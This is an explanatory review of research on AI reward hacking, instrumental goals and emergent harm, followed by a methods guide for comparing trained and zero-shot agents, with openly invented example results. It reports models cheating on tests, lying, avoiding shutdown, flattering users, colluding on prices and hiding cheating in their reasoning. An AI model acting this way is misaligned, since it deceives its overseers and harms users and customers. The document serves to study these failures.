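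In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Its cheating rate on new tasks with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%. It also took harmful actions slightly more often in a simulated workplace, but extreme misalignment stayed near zero. One version of the model, which they had first trained to follow a set of written rules, lied more often afterwards. But its lying also increased in a control run on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which they had not made easy to cheat on. Without that control, they might have blamed the cheating for an effect that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks can also produce.

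Models trained on the written rules, which included one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on code, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on unfamiliar writing tasks. Khursheed and colleagues used only one size of model, and every task in the main training allowed cheating, which is unlikely in normal development.

Rewarding cheating can make a model more harmful in unrelated situations, but the effect varies widely and is close to zero for some models. Published studies may overstate how often this happens, because researchers have less reason to publish experiments that find no effect.

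### One model at sixteen stages of training

Much reinforcement learning for language models rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, with no deliberate loopholes. Such training could still encourage *instrumental goals*, aims that help achieve almost any other aim, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for studying whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such goals. Comparing finished models from different developers can't isolate the effect of this training, because the models also differ in pretraining and size.

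*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each checkpoint responded to the same 76 scenarios. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and is asked whether it would consider subtle ways to manage them. A second language model judged whether each response showed instrumental goals.

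| Stage | Responses with instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that reinforcement learning made the model more harmful, while the final model suggests the opposite. Most of the early rise in harm occurred during preference tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Alparslan and colleagues emphasise the 13-point fall from the first stage to the last, but the fall from the start of reinforcement learning is 26 points.

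Between the first stage and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental goals and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rise after preference tuning is less certain. There, 18 scenarios changed one way and eight the other, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues did not test its intermediate checkpoints.

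They suggest that rewards for mathematics and code give a model little reason to seek power, so training may concentrate on other behaviour. Less reassuringly, the model may have kept the same tendencies but expressed them less often in its answers. The test also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their answers could have ended before any plan appeared. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain.

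Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown on questionnaires. That reward came from people's judgements of answers, which may favour different behaviour from a program that checks arithmetic. The models and tests also differed, so the type of reward is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

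### The same training on eleven models

The effect of a reward can also depend on the model being trained. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights each. The models advised simulated users, and another language model set the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted approval for a harmful plan or for their political opinions, and the other half were open to caution or other views. The paper measured harm by how much more a model encouraged or flattered the first group than the second.

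| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm after training |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, told that the user is vulnerable | −0.84 |
| General chatbot, asked about a harmful plan | +0.81 |
| General chatbot, asked about politics | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm as therapists but more as general chatbots. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the chatbot setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style that revealed who wanted approval. Larger models apparently responded better to explicit warnings but were also better at detecting and exploiting hints.

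In the therapy setting, several 7-billion-weight chat models showed little or no harmful behaviour after training. Two models of the same size without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes harmful responses rare, because a model can only be rewarded for responses it produces. This explanation would apply weakly, if at all, to a DRRN, which chooses almost at random at first and so will try theft early on.

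Harm scores measured before training did not reliably predict harm after training. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, started with no gap between the two groups of users, but the 4-billion-weight model later became more harmful than models a fraction of its size. Scores on MACHIAVELLI correlated only weakly with harm in the three settings (+0.13, −0.05 and −0.28). With 11 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected.

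The main limitation is that the users and their satisfaction were simulated. The measure also compares two groups of users, so a model that encouraged everyone's harmful plans equally would score zero.

### Reward hacking without training

A language model can also exploit a flawed reward while its weights stay fixed. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, calls this *in-context reward hacking*. It can happen when a model repeatedly revises its work in response to scores or other feedback.

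*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested such a loop with essays. One model wrote and judged the essays, using a separate prompt for each role. After each round, it revised them using its own criticism. People scored the essays by the same criteria. If the model's scores rise while the human scores stay level or fall, the revisions are raising the model's scores without improving the essays. Both sets of scores are for the same essays, so differences between kinds of agent can't explain the gap. The design's weakness is that human scores only approximate quality.

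The feedback can also come from outside. In *COBALT* (2026), language models wrote programs and received test results, some of which were wrong. The models could not change the tests, so the right response was to keep a correct program even when it was marked as failing. Even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect tests.

A prompt can store exploits that raise a score without improving performance, and later runs can reuse them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated change to a prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

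These quality failures involve no deception or violence, but they matter for comparisons of harm because a zero-shot agent that sees its points after each play is under some pressure to earn more. If theft earns points, this feedback could lead the agent to steal more often without any change to its weights.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

So far, pressure has come from training steps, rounds of revision and changes to prompts, which have no common unit. The amount of pressure can matter even within one method. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to attract "love" reactions began to end its messages with affectionate goodbyes. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses at baseline, 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8% with a heavy one. Only the model trained with the heavy weight repeated the goodbyes obviously.

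One common scale is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

D = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) ÷ π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible responses y. D is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π gives high probability to responses that were rare under π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

The scale is convenient for *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes n responses and a scoring program keeps the best. To see how far this moves the policy, rank all the responses the base model might give from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single response is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which favours high ranks. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives:

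D = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 1.84 for n = 16 and about 3.62 for n = 100. The derivation assumes no two responses tie, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the actual value.

At the ferry dock, for example, the only choices are theft and purchase. If the base model steals half the time and the scorer ranks theft higher, the best of 16 samples is theft unless all 16 are purchases, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. The divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, well below the bound of 1.84. If the scorer ranks purchase higher instead, the divergence is the same but the model almost never steals, so the same amount of pressure can maximise harm or nearly eliminate it.

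A large relative increase in harm can also come with only a small divergence from the base model. If the base model steals in 1% of its responses, picking the best of 16 responses with a scorer that favors theft raises this to about 15%, with a divergence of only 0.27 nats. Wahi argues more generally that distance from the base model can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking, because the result depends on where the scorer's errors lie.

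The relationship between selection pressure and quality also varies. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality rises and then falls as pressure increases under a broad class of selection methods. Wahi points out that a flawed score doesn't always have this effect. A scorer that gives every response exactly five points too many still ranks them correctly, so choosing from more samples does no damage.

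Some developers penalize a model during training for diverging from its starting point. When Golechha and colleagues did this with Olmo 32B, the model still learned to cheat, but it more often claimed in its written reasoning to be solving the problem honestly. They observed less misalignment with the penalty, so a comparison of harm after training should state whether the training included one.

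The scale doesn't work for an agent trained from scratch, such as the DRRN, because it has no pretrained policy to use as the base. A researcher could measure its distance from random play instead. An agent that always steals at the dock is 0.69 nats from a random one, the same figure as for the language model above. But these equal distances don't represent equal amounts of reward training, because the language model, unlike the random agent, had already learned about theft and ferries from text.

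Using the language model as the base for both agents doesn't solve the problem, because the distance would then combine the effects of reward with every other difference between the DRRN and the model. The distance would also be infinite if the DRRN ever took an action that the language model gave zero probability. This is probable if the harness always takes the model's most likely answer, because every other action then has zero probability.

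### Sellers that learn to charge more

Pricing offers a comparison between trained and zero-shot agents outside games. When two shops compete, each normally has a reason to undercut the other, which keeps prices down. If both keep their prices high, they earn more and customers pay more. Economists call prices above the competitive level *supracompetitive*. It would usually be illegal for the shops to agree to charge such prices, but software may reach them without any agreement.

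Calvano and colleagues studied this risk in 2020 with sellers trained by Q-learning, the method also used to train the ferry agent that learned to steal. With profit as their only reward, such sellers can learn to charge high prices through trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical obstacles: the sellers often need very long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

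Language models can reach the same kind of outcome much sooner. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model sellers in simulated markets quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels. The analysis suggests that concern about starting a price war contributed. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers that could trade in several goods divided the market between them, which reduced competition for each good.

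These results contradict the simple rule that only trained agents do harm. In the MACHIAVELLI replication, the DRRN did far more harm than the language model, which stayed close to random play. In pricing, however, language models overcharge without practice in the market. Pretraining may have taught them how competition generally works, including that price cuts invite retaliation, which a Q-learning seller can learn only from its own losses.

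The pair of studies doesn't show which kind of seller is more harmful, though. Researchers could compare final prices by calculating what share of the possible extra profit each seller obtains:

share = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a seller would earn 10 under full competition and 20 under a shared monopoly, a profit of 17 gives a share of 0.7. Two sellers with the same share could still cost customers different amounts if one reached it sooner. Suppose one raises its prices after 100 sales and the other after a million. If both learn while serving real customers, the first overcharges for far longer. If the second seller's owner trains it in a simulation, it can charge high prices from its first real sale, as long as real competitors behave like the simulated ones.

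Sellers of the same kind may also differ greatly. Fish and colleagues found that small, apparently harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially affected how far prices rose above the competitive level.

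## How should a comparison of harmfulness be designed and reported?

To explain why one agent did more harm than another, researchers have to choose which difference to test and keep the agents the same in every other way.

In a hypothetical study with invented settings and results, a research team suspects that trained agents are more harmful than zero-shot language models in choice-based text games. The team has a large collection of games with labels for harmful acts, an open-weight language model, and a small Q-learning network like the DRRN.

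### From a suspicion to three claims

The suspicion could mean several things, so the team splits it into three claims. They test each claim with its own contrast, a comparison of two conditions that differ in only one respect.

| Name | Claim | Contrast | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice claim | Practising for points makes the language model do more harm | Model with and without practice | Starting weights, history, instruction |
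| Network claim | After equal practice, the small network does more harm than the language model | Network and language model | Practice steps, games, information shown, goal |
| Instruction claim | Telling the language model to maximise points makes it do more harm | Score-maximising and neutral instruction | Weights, history, lack of practice |

The team should write down its claims, contrasts and expected results before running any agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends this order and warns against rerunning an experiment and trying new measures until the favoured algorithm wins. This mistake is easy to make with harm benchmarks because they measure many kinds of harm. A team that compared two equally harmful agents on 20 independent measures would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant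 difference at the 5% level.

The team therefore names violations per play as its main measure, scaled so that random play scores 100. It will also report points and play length, because skill and exposure both affect the number of violations.

Registering a plan in advance is a common recommendation for evaluations of AI systems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review of 52 studies of good practice, but the review left out tests of agents because standards for them had only begun to develop.

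### The grid

The team considers kind of agent, practice, history and instruction as factors, each with two settings, which makes 16 conditions. For equal practice, each kind of agent gets 600,000 environment steps in total, spread over 30 games. The team trains the language model's weights with reinforcement learning during practice. If the model instead learned from records of earlier plays, those records would have to be in its context, so the team could not test it with practice and only the current scene.

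These are the average harm scores (invented):

| Agent | Practice | What it receives | Neutral instruction | Told to maximise points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | Current scene | 94 | 98 |
| Language model | None | Full history | 90 | 108 |
| Language model | 600,000 steps | Current scene | 118 | 126 |
| Language model | 600,000 steps | Full history | 121 | 139 |
| Small network | None | Current scene | Impossible | 100 |
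| Small network | None | Full history | Impossible | 101 |
| Small network | 600,000 steps | Current scene | Impossible | 148 |
| Small network | 600,000 steps | Full history | Impossible | 151 |

Four conditions are impossible because the network can't read an instruction. Its reward serves as its instruction, so the team lists the network under the instruction to maximise points. The two conditions with an untrained network are possible but uninformative. With random weights, the network plays almost at random, so its score doesn't show how small networks behave once they can play.

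A team that copied the MACHIAVELLI design would compare the practised network with the unpractised language model, giving both only the current scene. The gap would be 148 − 98 = 50 points. The team can use the grid to break this gap into four steps. Giving the language model its history adds 10 points, practice then adds 31, switching to the network adds 12, and removing the network's history subtracts 3.

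Another route between the same two conditions leaves out history at every step. Practice then adds 28 points and switching to the network adds 22. The network accounts for 12 or 22 of the 50 points, depending on the route, because history changes the language model's score more than the network's. Both figures are correct, but a team that chose between them after seeing the results could nearly double the harm attributed to the network. This team's plan specified full history, so its figure is 12.

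Those 12 points still include the effects of pretraining and safety training, and they describe only this network and this model.

### Choosing games before measuring harm

The team draws 70 games at random from those that meet a written rule, which requires at least 20 scenes that offer both a harmful and a harmless choice. The team counts these scenes from the labels, without running an agent. It then randomly assigns 10 games to tuning, 30 to practice and testing, and 30 to a held-out set that no agent plays until the final test. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, chose their 30 games because trained agents had behaved badly in them.

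The harm score divides by the random agent's average, so the team runs the random agent first and replaces any game in which it averages less than one violation per play. Otherwise, in a game where random play averages 0.1 violations, an agent that commits one violation would score 1,000 and could dominate an average over 30 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in a benchmark whose users divided each score by that of a PPO agent, where a few tasks had a large influence on the mean.

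Before the main study, the team also checks its measurements by writing two simple programs, one that picks a harmful choice whenever it can and one that avoids harm whenever it can. If their scores are close, the labels or the harness must be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws that could distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms.

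The comparison also includes a null test, a method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to measure changes in a model's behaviour. The team tests the zero-shot language model twice and analyses the results as if they came from two agents. Because both sets of results come from the same model, a clear difference would suggest a fault in the procedure.

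### Equal tuning for prompts and training

People must choose settings for both agents. The language model has a prompt and, if it is trained on the task, a learning rate. The reinforcement-learning agent has a learning rate, a network size and a rule for trying new actions. An agent with good settings earns more points, which can raise or lower its harm score.

Patterson and colleagues show how much a poorly tuned baseline can affect a comparison. They repeated a well-known experiment on a simulated running robot, in which a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, SAC, had beaten the older DDPG. When they followed the paper's description, SAC scored lower than the paper reported. Its score matched the reported one when they added 10,000 random actions at the start of training, a step that was in some of the published code but not in the paper. They then gave DDPG settings tuned for the task.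 Without the random start for either algorithm, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC and probably better.

The simplest safeguard is to try the same number of settings for each agent. The team tries 12 prompts and then 12 training settings on the language model. The network has no prompt, so it gets 24 training settings. The team tests them all on the tuning games and chooses by points alone, without computing any harm scores. It then uses one prompt format in every language-model condition, changing only the sentence that states the goal. If the practised and unpractised models had separate formats, they would differ in format as well as practice.

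Equal numbers don't guarantee equal effort. A prompt takes minutes to test and a training setting may take days, and people may already know good settings for one agent. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, conclude that there may be "no simple way" to make such a comparison fair. They propose reporting the best score that a researcher could expect after trying n randomly chosen settings:

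expected best = Σ v × [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and each P is the share of tried settings whose score V meets the condition. Suppose five prompts earned 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28 points, and five network settings earned 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20. The formula gives:

| Settings tried | Language model | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
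| 5 | 23.9 | 19.6 |

The network leads after one try, and the language model leads after five. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal between two text classifiers. The simpler one was better with fewer than 10 trials, but the more complex one was better with more trials.

The formula slightly underestimates the best score because it can count the same setting twice. For two different prompts from the example, the average best score is 20, not 19.2. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. But bias may not be the most important fault. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

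Any remaining difference in tuning between the two agents could bias the harm scores in either direction, so the team reports the number and cost of tuning trials for each agent.

### Choosing a checkpoint without flattering it

The team saves a checkpoint every 30,000 steps, which gives 20 per training run. Suppose all 20 are equally good, and each one's score, averaged over a few plays, has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the best checkpoint looks about 9 points better than it is. With 100 checkpoints, the excess would be about 12.5 points. The zero-shot language model has no checkpoints to choose from, so its score is not inflated in this way.

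Choosing by points can also distort the harm score, even if nobody looks at harm when choosing. If plays with lucky points also tend to contain more harm, the chosen checkpoint will look too harmful:

excess harm = r × 1.87 × noise in the harm score

Here r is the correlation between the two kinds of noise. If r is 0.4 and the harm noise is 10 points, the excess is about 7.5 points.

Agarwal and colleagues found a published ranking that probably depended on how the algorithms were scored. Researchers had reported that one algorithm, CURL, beat another, DER, on a set of Atari games, but the CURL score used a maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than the published CURL result. Their own runs, scored consistently, strongly suggested that DER was better.

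The team removes the bias by choosing each run's checkpoint by points on one set of plays and then measuring points and harm on another. Patterson and colleagues recommend the same two stages for choosing training settings, with new random seeds in the second. They note that the first stage may pick a setting that isn't the best, and that a precise measurement in the second stage can hide that uncertainty.

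Researchers can also average several evaluations instead of choosing a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues averaged the last five scheduled evaluations of every training run. This average describes the end of training, while a chosen checkpoint describes the version a developer would probably release, so the plan should specify which one the comparison will use.

### Paired differences and their uncertainty

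The team trains five copies of each practised agent from different random seeds. In the final test, every agent plays each game ten times. To test the practice claim, the team averages the scores within each game and subtracts the unpractised model's average from the practised model's. The 30 differences, one per game, have a mean of 31 points and a standard deviation of 60.

The 95% interval for the average comes from the standard error and a multiplier t, which is 2.05 for 30 games:

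half-width = t × s ÷ √G = 2.05 × 60 ÷ √30 ≈ 22

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences and G is the number of games. The interval runs from 9 to 53 points. Four times as many games would roughly halve its width. With 30 games, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 32 points, but less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

Pairing by game makes the interval much narrower because subtracting scores within each game removes the variation that both models share. Some games contain far more harm than others for any agent. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 100 across games and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.82, comparing the averages as if they came from different games would give a half-width of about 52 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same method for language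 models that answer the same questions, and suggests publishing the correlation too.

Ten plays of the same game provide less information than one play of each of ten games, because repeated plays of a game are not independent. The difference between the two plays in a pair has a standard deviation of about 112 points, so treating all 300 pairs as independent would give a confidence interval with a half-width of 13 points instead of 22. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

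Training runs add another source of uncertainty. If one run happens to produce an unusually harmful agent, its scores may be high in all 30 games, and adding games will not average that out. The team calculates each run's average over the games and finds a standard deviation of 10 points between language-model runs and 20 between network runs. It adds this variation to the variation between games:

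standard error² = s² ÷ G + r₁² ÷ R₁ + r₂² ÷ R₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the standard deviations between runs for the two agents, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of runs. An agent that did not train contributes nothing. For the network claim, with the same s of 60, the sum is 120 + 20 + 80 = 220, which gives a standard error of 14.8. These are the results (invented):

| Claim | Difference in harm score | 95% interval, games only | 95% interval, games and runs |
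|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 31 | 9 to 53 | 7 to 55 |
| Network | 12 | −10 to 34 | −19 to 43 |
| Instruction | 18 | 7 to 29 | 7 to 29 |

The results from these games support the practice and instruction claims, although the practice effect could be small. The result for the network claim is too uncertain to show which agent does more harm, or that the two do equal harm. To show equal harm, the team would have needed to decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore, such as 15 points either way, and then obtain an interval within those limits. An interval that extends 31 points to each side of its centre is too wide to fit.

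Because the team is testing three claims, it also checks whether chance could easily have produced one of the positive results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The team's p-values are 0.003 for the instruction claim, 0.013 for the practice claim and 0.43 for the network claim, so the first two pass. *evalci* applies the correction to all pairs of models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

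The team could also calculate intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing samples from its own results and recording how much the average changes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a version that draws training runs separately within each task and keeps the tasks fixed. That interval covers new training runs on the same tasks. The team wants to generalise to other games of this type, so it has to draw games as well. It should also draw each training run whole, because the same trained agent plays all 30 games.

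### Rare but very harmful agents

Five training runs can easily miss a rare failure. Patterson and colleagues describe a standard value-learning algorithm that performed very badly in about 5% of its runs on a small navigation task. At that rate, five runs would include no such failure 77% of the time, and ten would include none about 60% of the time. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for comparing two algorithms.

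When only three to ten runs are available, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes rankings by points more stable. However, the interquartile mean is a poor main measure of harm, because the results it drops may include those of the most harmful agents. Patterson and colleagues similarly object to using it when failures are a real property of an algorithm.

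Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting, for every possible score, the share of results above it, which suits harm better. The team has 150 results for each practised agent, one for every combination of game and training run. 12% of the network's results are above 300, compared with 4% of the language model's. This difference was hard to see in the averages, which were 151 and 139. The team also keeps any training run that collapses, since removing it would hide a failure that can happen when people train such an agent.

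### Results on the held-out games

On the held-out games, the practised language model scores only 6 points higher than the unpractised one, with an interval from −12 to 24. To conclude that practice increases harm only in familiar games, the team would need an interval for the difference between the two effects, 31 − 6 = 25 points. Even if the variation between training runs cancels out, that interval runs from about −1 to 51, which includes zero. The results therefore suggest that most of the extra harm is specific to the practised games, but they don't establish it.

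### What to report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing against their list of details to report. None included every item, and only 10% stated how many settings the researchers had tried. Comparisons of trained and zero-shot agents need a longer list, because the two agents differ in more ways. The invented study's report could include this table:

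| Item | Language model with practice | Small network with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Practice steps | 600,000 per run, all copies together | 600,000 per run, all copies together |
| Practice plays | 6,250, average 96 steps | 5,000, average 120 steps |
| Parallel environments | 8 copies, 75,000 steps each | 8 copies, 75,000 steps each |
| Pretraining | General text; model version and date; result of a check for game guides | None |
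| Safety training | By the developer, details unpublished | None |
| Context | Full history, up to 32,000 tokens | Current scene and a recurrent state |
| Tools | None | None |
| Instruction | Exact wording in an appendix | None; reward equals points |
| Invalid replies | 0.8%; one retry, then a random choice | Cannot occur |
| Settings tried | 12 prompts, 12 training settings | 24 training settings |
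| Selection rule | Most points among 20 checkpoints, on separate plays | The same |
| Training runs | 5, all reported | 5, all reported |
| Test | 30 practised and 30 held-out games, 10 plays each | The same |
| Training cost, at $2 per processor-hour | $4,800 | $120 |

The report should list the zero-shot language model in its own column, with zero practice steps and no selection rule. It should also give every agent's points, play length and harm in each game, so that readers can calculate other measures.

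Software can collect some of these details automatically. The harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records tokens and costs. It also separates the agent's code from the benchmark's code, so researchers can change one without rewriting the other.

Zero-shot agents also need repeated runs, even though they are not trained for the task. In the Pokémon race that Karten and colleagues organised, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to finish with the same harness. The slowest run took about three times as long as the fastest, so a single run could have given a misleading measure of its speed.

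### A cheaper study

A small team can't afford five training runs of a language model in each of several conditions. Patterson and colleagues advise against doing the same experiment with too few runs. They compare such a team to a laboratory that can afford only one rat and so has to study something else.

The instruction claim is a good choice because it requires no training. The team can also save money by using more games and fewer plays. Suppose that the true difference between two conditions varies between games with a standard deviation of 50 points, and that chance in a single pair of plays adds a standard deviation of 100. With K plays per game in each condition, the half-width is:

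t × √( (50² + 100² ÷ K) ÷ G )

| Games | Plays per game | Total plays per condition | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 22 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 33 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 22 |

Playing 50 games three times each gives the same precision as playing 30 games ten times each, with half as many plays in total. Adding games is less efficient for agents that need training, because each additional game also requires training steps.

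The study needs 300 plays in total for two instructions. With full history, a play of 100 steps takes about a million input tokens, so the study would cost $150 at an assumed price of $0.50 per million. The team should still draw the games at random, write down its plan and set aside ten other games for choosing the prompt format.

If the small team is more interested in training, it can test checkpoints that a developer has already published, as Alparslan and colleagues did with OLMo, and pay only for the test plays. Because the developer would have chosen the reward, the result would be about the developer's training, not about practice in the games. The team could also afford to train a small network many times. At $24 per run, the cost given in the reporting table, 30 runs with a harm penalty and 30 without would cost $1,440. That study could show whether the penalty reduces harm in the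 network and how often training produces an unusually harmful network.
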